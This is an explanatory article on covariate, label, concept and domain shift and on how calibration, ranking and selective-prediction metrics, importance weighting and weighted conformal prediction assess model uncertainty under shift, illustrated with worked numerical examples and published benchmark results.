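# Covariate, domain and compositional shift in the evaluation of model uncertainty

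## What does a test of model uncertainty measure, and what can shift?

A predictive model in machine learning maps an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a set of blood values, to an output, such as a category, an answer or a diagnosis. Many models also attach a confidence score to each output, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. A clinic, for example, may accept a model's reading of a scan when the confidence is high and send the scan to a radiologist when it is low. Research on model uncertainty examines whether confidence scores are good enough for decisions like this.

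The usual check is to run the model on a random held-out part of the collected data and compare its confidence scores with the results. Held-out data resemble the training data by construction, but the data in actual use often don't. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, all unrelated to the disease. A test on a random held-out sample from the same collection would have confirmed both the classifier's accuracy and its confidence.

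The general name for this problem is distribution shift. For an input x with correct output y, the joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each pair. The training data has distribution p_tr, and the data on which people test or use the model has distribution p_te. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which p_tr(x,y) ≠ p_te(x,y). They found six other names for the same idea in the literature of the time. This definition is so broad that it gives little guidance on how to test anything, and most of the useful distinctions depend on which part of the joint distribution has changed.

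### Two ways to factor the data

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The term p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y|x), the conditional, is the distribution of correct outputs for a given input. For a sharp photograph of a cat, the conditional puts nearly all its probability on "cat", while for a badly blurred one it might put 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog". The term p(y) describes how common each output is, and p(x|y) describes what the inputs look like for a given output.

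Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p(y|x) itself, such as doubt about what a blurred photograph shows, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what p(y|x) is. It comes from having too little relevant data, so more data can reduce it.

Both factorisations always hold, but one of them usually follows the order in which the data arose. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that a credit card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the input comes first. In medicine, the disease produces the symptoms, so the label comes first. Less obviously, the label also came first in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because volunteers filled in forms that told them which digit to write, as mmahsereci's blog post *Dataset Shifts* points out. The order matters because a change in the world may alter one step of the process and not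 the other.

### Which factor changes

In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes, but p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

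In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on half spam and half legitimate mail, then used where only 10 percent of messages are spam. Suppose a certain phrase is nine times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. In the training set, a message with that phrase is spam with probability 0.9. In the real inbox there are nine legitimate messages for every spam message, so the two ratios cancel and the probability is 0.5. A confidence of 0.9 that was accurate in training is now far too high, even though people write both kinds of message as they did before. The example also shows that a shift that changes only one factor in p(x|y)p(y) can change both factors in p(y|x)p(x).

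In concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. The textbook chapter's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the right translation of the same word depends on where the reader lives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, since p(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect without new labels. If everybody started calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the photographs would stay the same, so a shift detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data whether or not the prediction is wrong, would not detect the change.

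In full shift, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) mentions the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A sentiment classifier that moves from one kind of review to the other meets different vocabulary, and some familiar phrases change meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set such cases aside as rarer than other kinds of shift and, in their view at the time, impossible to solve.

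Papers use different names for these shifts. For example, Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call "concept shift".

All these definitions compare p(y|x) before and after the shift, which is difficult when the test inputs are of a kind that training never contained. The relevant concept is the support of a distribution, loosely the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. With continuous inputs, every point has probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the exact definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.

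In an example that the textbook chapter presents as covariate shift, a classifier is trained only on photographs of cats and dogs and tested only on cartoons of them. The cartoons lie outside the support of the training data, so the training distribution doesn't determine p_tr(y|x) for a cartoon. A conditional probability is fixed only where the condition has some chance of occurring. Chen and Xia prove that the expected value of such a conditional is arbitrary once the test support extends beyond the training support, so the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value there. Importance weights, the ratios p_te(x)/p_tr(x) that statisticians use to correct for covariate shift, also become infinite there because p_tr(x) is zero. Chen and Xia's replacement measure compares the conditional at each test input with the conditional at nearby training inputs. It pairs the inputs by optimal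 transport, which matches two distributions by moving one onto the other with as little total movement as possible.

Anyone who says that p(y|x) is the same for cartoons as for photographs is relying on knowledge from outside the data, namely that people would call a cartoon cat a cat. That is a sensible assumption for cats, but a similar assumption is much less obvious for images from a new scanner in a hospital that has its own diagnostic habits.

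Domain shift means the test data come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital, topic or database. Compositional shift means the test items combine parts that each occurred in training but never together. For example, a model trained on red circles and blue squares might have to name a blue circle. These terms describe where the data come from or how someone built them, but don't specify which factor has changed.

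### Three jobs for a confidence score

There are several ways to judge a confidence score, and a test has to use one of them. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct predictions. For example, about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Ranking is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones by giving the right ones higher confidence. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, usually so that a person can take over.

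Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that calibration and ranking are independent. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the errors. A model can also score every right answer above every wrong one even though all its scores are far too high.

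Much of the early work on uncertainty in neural networks concerned calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of that time became worse calibrated even as their error rate fell. To correct this, they favoured temperature scaling, which rescales the model's raw class scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, before they are converted to probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling does not affect classification accuracy, because the top-scoring class stays the same. Developers with suitable data can therefore repair a model's calibration without changing its answers.

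Whether abstention needs calibrated scores depends on how the user sets the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it often doesn't need them. A user who wants to pass the least certain 20% of cases to a human, or to keep the error rate below 5%, can choose the threshold on a validation set (labelled data held out for such choices), and only the order of the scores matters. Calibration matters a great deal when a user sets the threshold by weighing how bad an error would be against how bad abstaining would be, because the user then has to treat the score as a probability.

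### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a test set contains N predictions. Let c_i be the confidence in prediction i, and let a_i be 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the mean of the a_i.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common measure of miscalibration. The tester groups the predictions into bins of similar confidence and computes, for each bin b with n_b predictions, the share that is right (acc_b) and the mean confidence (conf_b):

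ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Zero is the best possible value. The result depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily.

The Brier score is a mean squared error. For a classifier that gives a probability to every class, Jaeger and colleagues sum the squared difference between each class's probability and its true value (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), and average over the test set. When only the confidence in the chosen answer is available, the shorter form is

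Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − a_i)²

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of −log p_i, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the correct class of item i. If only the confidence c_i in the chosen answer is known, the term is −log c_i for a right answer and −log(1 − c_i) for a wrong one, so one wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes the score infinite. The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Both scores reward calibration and ranking together, so a poor value does not show which of the two is at fault. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues object to using them to test error detection.

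AUROC for failures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some methods for estimating confidence change how the classifier is trained. If such a method makes the classifier produce more errors that are easy to detect, AUROC can rise while the system as a whole gets worse.

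In selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers at a given confidence threshold, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold from the highest confidence to the lowest traces out the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

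Some methods output a set of candidate answers in place of a single one, for instance {cat, fox}, and aim for the set to contain the truth in, say, 90% of cases. Prediction-set coverage is the observed share:

coverage of sets = (1/N) · (number of items whose correct answer lies in the set)

The coverage of prediction sets is a different quantity from coverage in selective prediction. Sets that list every possible answer always reach 100% coverage, so the average set size has to be reported with it.

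### Ten predictions, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with many possible answers, and its confidences and results are as follows. We will use the third row later.

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
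| Half the confidence | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Seven of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.70, the same as the mean confidence. If the five highest confidences go in one bin and the five lowest in another, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, the lower bin has 0.55 and 0.60, and the ECE is 0.05. A single bin would give an ECE of 0, and ten bins with one prediction each would give 0.35. Ten predictions are far too few for a meaningful ECE, and small shifted test sets have the same problem even when they contain more than ten predictions.

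The squared differences for the Brier score run from 0.0025 for prediction 1 to 0.7225 for prediction 3, the confident mistake. They add up to 1.75, which gives a Brier score of 0.175.

The failure AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which gives 21 pairs. Two right answers rank above the mistake at 0.85, six above the mistake at 0.60, and all seven above the mistake at 0.30. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.714.

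At 50% coverage, the model gives only predictions 1 to 5. One of them is wrong, so the risk is 20%, compared with 30% when it gives all ten.

Now halve every confidence and leave the answers alone.

| Measure | Original confidences | Halved confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE (two bins) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.306 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.532 | 0.807 |
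| AUROC for failures | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AURC | 0.187 | 0.187 |

Halving the scores keeps their order, so metrics that depend only on the order and the answers, such as AUROC, do not change. The model is now badly underconfident, and the ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood all get worse. Readers therefore cannot detect this damage from AUROC alone, or tell from the Brier score alone whether the ranking has suffered.

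Whether halving the scores matters depends on the user. Someone who always passes the less certain half of the cases to a human gets the same result from either set of scores. But suppose a human check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of 3. Letting the model answer then has the lower expected loss when 3 · (1 − c) is below 1, which means the confidence c exceeds two thirds. With the original scores, the model answers six questions, gets one wrong and passes on four, for a total loss of 7. With the halved scores, no confidence exceeds two thirds, so all ten questions go to the human and the loss is 10. Letting the model answer every question would have given a loss of 9.

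The AURC in the table is the average of the risk at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. (Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives a slightly different value.) A few very confident errors dominate the AURC, and in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this as a defect. For example, moving the mistake at rank 3 to rank 1, above the two right answers that preceded it, raises the AURC from 0.187 to 0.337, although only two of the 21 pairs change order.

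Traub and colleagues propose to divide the number of wrong answers above the threshold by all N inputs, in place of the number answered, and to take the area under that curve. The resulting measure, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors, and it follows directly from AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten predictions this is 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105, and moving the confident mistake to first place raises it only to 0.125. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.045, and random scores would give 0.15 on average. AURC's extra weight on the most confident errors can be useful, since a user who answers only the most confident 10% of inputs has good reason to care about an error among them. However, Traub and colleagues found that some of the most confident errors on a standard image set were ambiguous or mislabelled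 pictures, so the extra weight may fall on faults in the labels. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six.

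## What does covariate shift change, and how should uncertainty be tested under it?

Covariate shift changes how often each kind of input occurs but not p(y|x). A model that gave the right probabilities for every input would therefore need no correction. Real models do better on some inputs than on others, so their average loss and calibration depend on the mix of inputs.

In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift in regression, where training and test inputs follow different distributions but outputs depend on inputs in the same way. If the model family contains the true relationship, ordinary fitting will find it with enough data. If the family is too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie, so the line that best fits the training data may fit the test data poorly. Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example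 by how common its input is in testing relative to training.

### Importance weighting

Write ℓ(x,y) for the model's loss on input x when the correct output is y. The expected loss on the test distribution is

E_te[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x,y) p(y|x) p_te(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ ℓ(x,y) p(y|x) · [p_te(x) / p_tr(x)] · p_tr(x) dy dx

= E_tr[w(x) ℓ], with w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x)

The first line relies on covariate shift, because it uses the same p(y|x) for testing as for training. The second line multiplies and divides by p_tr(x), which works only if p_tr(x) is above zero wherever p_te(x) is, meaning that the test support lies inside the training support. If 20% of test inputs lie outside the training support, the weights average 0.8 over the training distribution instead of 1, and the weighted loss leaves out those inputs, so it doesn't depend on how well the model predicts them.

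The loss can be any quantity that averages over examples, such as the error rate or the Brier score. Testers who have labels only from the source (the data used to fit the model) can therefore estimate performance on the target (the shifted data the model is used on). They seldom know w, but can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's odds that an input came from the target estimate w.

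Weighting costs precision. If a few examples carry most of the weight, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a much smaller sample. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

With equal weights, the ESS is the number of examples. Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B, which are equally common in the source, while the target has 10% A and 90% B. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B, and 100 source examples have an ESS of 61. If B made up only 1% of the source, each B example would have a weight of 90, and a thousand labelled examples, ten of them type B, would have an ESS of about 12.

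### How calibration fails when p(y|x) stays fixed

Suppose the model answers 90% of type A inputs and 70% of type B inputs correctly, and gives both a confidence of 0.8. The share of correct answers at that confidence is

source: 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.80

target: 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.72

The model is perfectly calibrated on the source and overconfident by eight points on the target, although neither type of input has changed. Its confidence was already too low for every A input and too high for every B input, but these errors cancelled out in the source.

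Let a(x) be the chance that the model's answer to x is correct. It depends only on the model and on p(y|x), so covariate shift doesn't change it. The observed accuracy at confidence c is the average of a(x) over the inputs that receive confidence c, and a new mix of inputs can change that average. If the confidence score equals a(x) for every input, the average at confidence c is c for any mix. In the example, this score would be 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. Mean confidence and accuracy on the target would both fall to 0.72, and the model would stay calibrated.

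Both scores have zero calibration error on the source, so calibration there cannot distinguish them. Their failure AUROCs on the source do differ, at 0.5 for the constant score and 0.66 for the exact score. On the target, the exact score's AUROC falls to 0.54 because nearly all inputs there are of type B and share one score. A drop in AUROC under covariate shift therefore does not prove that the scores have got worse. The target may just contain fewer easy cases to compare with the hard ones.

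### The expectation consistency condition

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turned this reasoning into a condition for when calibration survives. Let S be the model's vector of class probabilities, and let Y_k = 1 mean that class k is correct. Under covariate shift, P_source(Y_k = 1 | S) = P_target(Y_k = 1 | S) for every class k if and only if

E_source[P(Y_k = 1 | X) | S] = E_target[P(Y_k = 1 | X) | S]

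This follows from the law of total probability. The chance of class k given a score is the average of P(Y_k = 1 | X) over the inputs with that score, so the two sides of the condition are the two chances being compared. In the example with types A and B, the averages are 0.80 and 0.72, so the condition fails.

This condition is weaker than requiring equal input distributions. Dong and colleagues give a case in which source inputs are normally distributed around −0.5 and target inputs around +0.5. For x between −2 and 2, class 1 has a true probability of 1 − 0.5|x|, and the model gives it 1 − 0.25x². Because both functions are symmetric about zero, the only inputs that share a score are x and −x, and their true probabilities are equal. At x = 1 and x = −1, the model gives 0.75 but the true probability is 0.5. The model is therefore badly calibrated, but equally so on source and target. The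 condition preserves the model's source calibration, whether that calibration is good or bad.

The training loss that follows from the condition is the size of the gap between the two averages, averaged over the scores that occur in the target:

L = E over target scores S of ‖ E_source[P(Y|X) | S] − E_target[P(Y|X) | S] ‖

To compute the loss, Dong and colleagues group similar scores into soft bins and estimate P(Y|X) with an extra output layer, trained on source labels with the rest of the network fixed. They then add it to the ordinary classification loss. The method needs target inputs but no target labels. They offer it as an alternative to importance weighting, which becomes unstable when the ratio p_te(x)/p_tr(x) is large or unbounded.

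They tested it on handwritten and photographed digits, on four styles of picture, and on a network trained on ImageNet photographs that had to classify sketches. They treat these changes of data source as covariate shift, which other researchers would dispute. The table gives the ECE in percent for two of the hardest cases.

| Method | Other digit sets → house-number photographs (LeNet-5) | ImageNet photographs → sketches (ViT-L) |
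|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 61.9 | 55.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3 | 53.7 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 63.7 | 32.7 |
| Distributionally robust learning | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Synthetic target data (PseudoCal) | 52.4 | 15.7 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5 | 12.9 |

The new loss did best in both cases and in most of the others. In the tests of top-class calibration, it changed accuracy by about two points at most. Still, a calibration error of 12.9 or 21.5 points is large for anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities. With target labels, Dong and colleagues reduced the error to between 1 and 1.5 points in these two cases.

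The method's main weakness is its estimate of P(Y|X). Anyone who knew P(Y|X) exactly could report it as the confidence and would not need the loss. The extra layer learns P(Y|X) from photographs and then has to estimate it for sketches, which lie outside the source support. On the hardest tests, the method therefore depends on the same kind of extrapolation that made the original scores unreliable. The theorem assumes the true P(Y|X) is given, so it does not guarantee the improvement in the table, which is an empirical result.

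### Ways to build the test

The cleanest test starts from one labelled pool and splits it by x alone. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, choose one input v, such as air temperature at a power plant, and standardise it to z. Each row goes into the source with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^{1.5z})

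and otherwise into the target. A row one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of landing in the source, and one that far below has an 82% chance. Since the draw ignores y, the two parts have the same p(y|x) by construction. The weights are also known exactly up to a constant, because (1 − π)/π = e^{1.5z}. Both parts have labels, so testers can measure calibration on the target directly and can check any weighted estimate against it.

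Selecting rows "by x alone" has to mean selecting them by inputs that the model receives. One dataset in the benchmark comes from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Lawal and colleagues select its rows by calendar time, which is not one of the model's inputs. The sensor ages and reacts to the weather, so the same readings can correspond to different levels of carbon monoxide in July and in January. A split by time can therefore change p(y|x), and Lawal and colleagues do not count it as pure covariate shift.

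A single shifted test set covers only one severity of shift, so it helps to build several of increasing severity. Lawal and colleagues use a random split, a soft shift like the one above, and a hard shift in which, for most of their datasets, the target lies wholly beyond the source range. Image researchers similarly blur or darken a test set by degrees. Comparing the levels shows whether confidence falls along with accuracy, and at what severity it stops doing so.

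Testers who have no target labels can use a weighted calibration error. It applies the importance-weighting identity inside each confidence bin b. With W_b as the sum of the weights in the bin and W as the sum of all weights,

weighted ECE = Σ_b (W_b / W) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b and conf_b are now weighted means. For types A and B with equal source shares, the ordinary ECE is 0 and the weighted ECE is 0.08, which is the true error on the target. When B makes up only 1% of a thousand source examples, the weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 0.13, so an error of 0.08 disappears in the noise. Testers should report the ESS with the result, preferably for each bin, and should not use the measure at all for target inputs outside the source support.

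### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same weights to build prediction sets or intervals. In the ordinary split version, developers fit a model on part of the data and compute an error score, such as |y − prediction|, for each point in a separate calibration set. For a 95% interval, they take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores and extend the interval that far on either side of each new prediction. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, a condition that covariate shift breaks.

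The weighted version gives calibration point i the probability w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x*)), where x* is the new input. The new input gets the remaining probability, w(x*) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x*)), and an error score of infinity because its true error is unknown. The 95th percentile of this weighted distribution sets the width of the interval. If the weights are exact and the target support lies inside the source support, the 95% guarantee holds on the target.

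When the new input has more than 5% of the total probability, no finite score reaches the 95th percentile and the interval becomes infinite. With 99 calibration points of weight 1, this happens once w(x*) exceeds 99/19, or about 5.2. Lawal and colleagues treat an infinite interval as an abstention. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it counts toward the 95% guarantee, and the finite intervals a user can act on may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Test results therefore have to include the abstention rate, the number of finite intervals, and the share of those intervals that contain the true value.

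### Corrupted images

The best-known early study of uncertainty under shift used severity levels. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, and tested them on 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels each. They compared

- the plain network's highest class probability
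- the same after temperature scaling on clean validation data
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages many passes
- ensembles of ten networks trained from different random starts
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight
- cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that act on the last layer only.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, whatever the method. The table shows ECE across all the corrupted test sets.

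| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images and much less well on heavily corrupted ones. This fits the example with types A and B, because a single number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on average over clean images won't necessarily suit a test set full of harder ones. Ensembles held up best at high severity. Doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, to test whether this was only an effect of size, gave no gain at medium or high severity. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

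Some results differed between datasets. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best scores under heavy shift, whereas the authors could not get it to work well on ImageNet. On advertisement-click data with some categories replaced by random tokens, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse median ECE than no calibration (0.113 against 0.097). The shifted newsgroup posts came from topics that were missing from training. This is new-class shift, where no available answer is correct, so that experiment does not measure calibration under covariate shift.

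Ovadia and colleagues tested networks from 2019, so their exact figures may not apply to later ones. But their finding that good calibration on clean data is only weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data doesn't depend on any particular network, since the arithmetic in the two-type example leads to the same conclusion.

### Is a heavily corrupted image still a case of covariate shift?

Ovadia and colleagues describe the corrupted images as covariate shift because the correct label is still one of the known classes. Each corrupted picture keeps the label of the original, so a blurred cat is still labelled "cat". But covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same, where x is the picture the model receives, not the scene that was photographed.

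When blur removes the top bar of a handwritten 7, it leaves a plain vertical stroke. In clean data nearly every such stroke is a 1, so p(1|x) is close to 1. If the test set has as many 7s without bars as it has 1s, p(1|x) is about one half for the same x. Both the conditional and the input distribution have changed, so this is full shift. A model that learned the clean conditional perfectly would be nearly certain of its answer on every stroke and wrong on about half of them. Rotation can have the same effect, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6.

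Most photographs that are heavily corrupted don't closely resemble any clean one. They fall outside the training support, so the training data don't determine p(y|x) for them, as with the cartoon cats. When the corruption is mild, people still recognise the object, so it is reasonable to assume that p(y|x) hasn't changed.

If blur has removed the evidence for the label, even an ideal model would make many mistakes and should report low confidence, but if the evidence is still there, low accuracy is a weakness of the model. Accuracy against the original labels does not distinguish these cases. Testers could do so by showing the corrupted pictures to several people who have not seen the originals. Where these people agree on the label, the evidence has survived. Where they disagree, their answers give a rough estimate of p(y|x) to compare with the model's probabilities. Calibration error remains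 well defined in either case, but once the corruption is severe enough, it no longer measures the effect of covariate shift alone.

### Making the prior depend on the test input

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it with the training data. The resulting posterior is the same for every test input. Predictions can still become less certain at unusual inputs, because sets of weights that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that this effect is not enough and that the test input should influence which weights are plausible.

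They also object to methods that raise uncertainty according to how far an input lies from the training data, because distance alone does not distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. For example, a classifier with one input and one decision boundary can do well on the whole range, including inputs far from any it has seen, if its training inputs cluster near the boundary. If the training inputs lie only at the two extremes, it will make errors in the middle, because it never learned where the boundary is.

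The VIDS method replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the training inputs and on the new input x*. For two classes, the logarithm of this prior contains, for each input, the term log p(0|x,θ) + log p(1|x,θ), where θ are the model's weights. The term reaches its maximum of −1.39 when both classes have probability 0.5, and drops to −4.62 when either class has probability 0.99. The prior therefore favours weights that give the two classes similar probabilities, both at x* and at the training inputs. Where there is training data, the labels counteract this preference.

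The method has to learn how to adjust to shifted inputs before any arrive, so Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random subsamples of the training data, which differ from the full set by chance, and treat them as artificial shifts. They prove that if the target support lies inside the source support, enough subsamples will, with high probability, include one whose binned distribution is within a given tolerance of the target's. The number of subsamples the proof requires grows exponentially as that tolerance shrinks, but their experiments used between 10 and 30. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but does not explain its results.

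In a simulated classification task, the training data had no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, the middle of the range, but the test data covered the whole range. VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018, 0.034 and 0.099 for three distance-based methods. Its accuracy was 90.0%, the same as the most accurate of the three.

For real data, Slavutsky and Blei report only accuracy and prediction error. In three tests on photographs of faces, 90% of the 500 training images had a certain attribute, such as pale skin, and 10% did not, with the shares reversed in the test set. This design is sensible because both groups appear in training, so support is not a problem. It is also demanding, since weighting the training images to match the test set would leave an ESS of about 62. VIDS had the highest accuracy in all three tests and in three more with corrupted images. It therefore predicted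 well, but a method for quantifying uncertainty also needs a test of its uncertainty, and Slavutsky and Blei give calibration figures only for the simulation.

### Engineering regression under graded shift

Lawal and colleagues, in a preprint of October 2026, tested uncertainty directly and on a larger scale. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven public engineering datasets, tuned every method on source data only, and repeated each run five times with different random splits. On five datasets, the soft shift is the pure covariate shift described above, and the hard shift is extrapolation. In the hard shift for the concrete dataset, for example, the source contains samples up to 28 days old and the target contains only older ones. The other two datasets are the street sensor and a set of turbofan engines that develop a new kind of fault. On these two, both the soft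 and hard shifts can change p(y|x).

The table shows the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, averaged over all seven datasets. The last column shows the mean interval width under hard shift, as a fraction of the output's full range.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
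| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression* | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

*Finite intervals only. Under hard shift, the method gave any on only four of the seven datasets.

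On random splits, most of these methods come close to the nominal 95% coverage, so that column alone gives little reason to prefer one to another. Soft shift lowers coverage by a few points on average and by more in the worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, Lawal and colleagues formed the subgroups by dividing the shift variable into bands. Coverage on these datasets is lowest in the band farthest from the source data, where a reliable interval would be most useful.

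Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval covered between 40% and 75% of the true values. Mean coverage was much lower under extrapolation (46%) than under changes in p(y|x) (81%). This comparison rests on two datasets, so it doesn't show that changes in p(y|x) are generally mild.

The methods failed in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the last value on which they split. For buildings with 40% glazing, they predicted a heating load of 22.8, which they had learned at 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4, and their intervals contained about 2% to 4% of the true values. Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, sometimes so much that the intervals are useless. In an untuned run on a naval turbine dataset, one reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the range of the output.

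Under hard shift, deep ensembles kept much of their ability to rank predictions by error. The median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, but the 95% intervals were too narrow and covered only 60% of the true values. A user could still use the widths to choose which predictions to send to a human, but could not rely on the stated coverage.

Weighted conformal prediction behaved as its theory predicts, but it often abstained. On the five datasets with pure covariate shift, its finite intervals covered 94% of true values on average under soft shift, but it abstained on 31% of inputs. Abstention rose as the effective sample size (ESS) fell. It abstained on 76% of inputs for yacht resistance (ESS 7), 26% for concrete (ESS 38), and none for the power plant and the naval turbine (ESS 130 or more). Errors in the estimated weights were not the cause. When Lawal and colleagues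 substituted exact weights on the six datasets for which they had a formula, abstention went from 26% to 28%. Better estimates of w would therefore not have helped here, but more labelled source data from the region where target inputs are concentrated probably would have.

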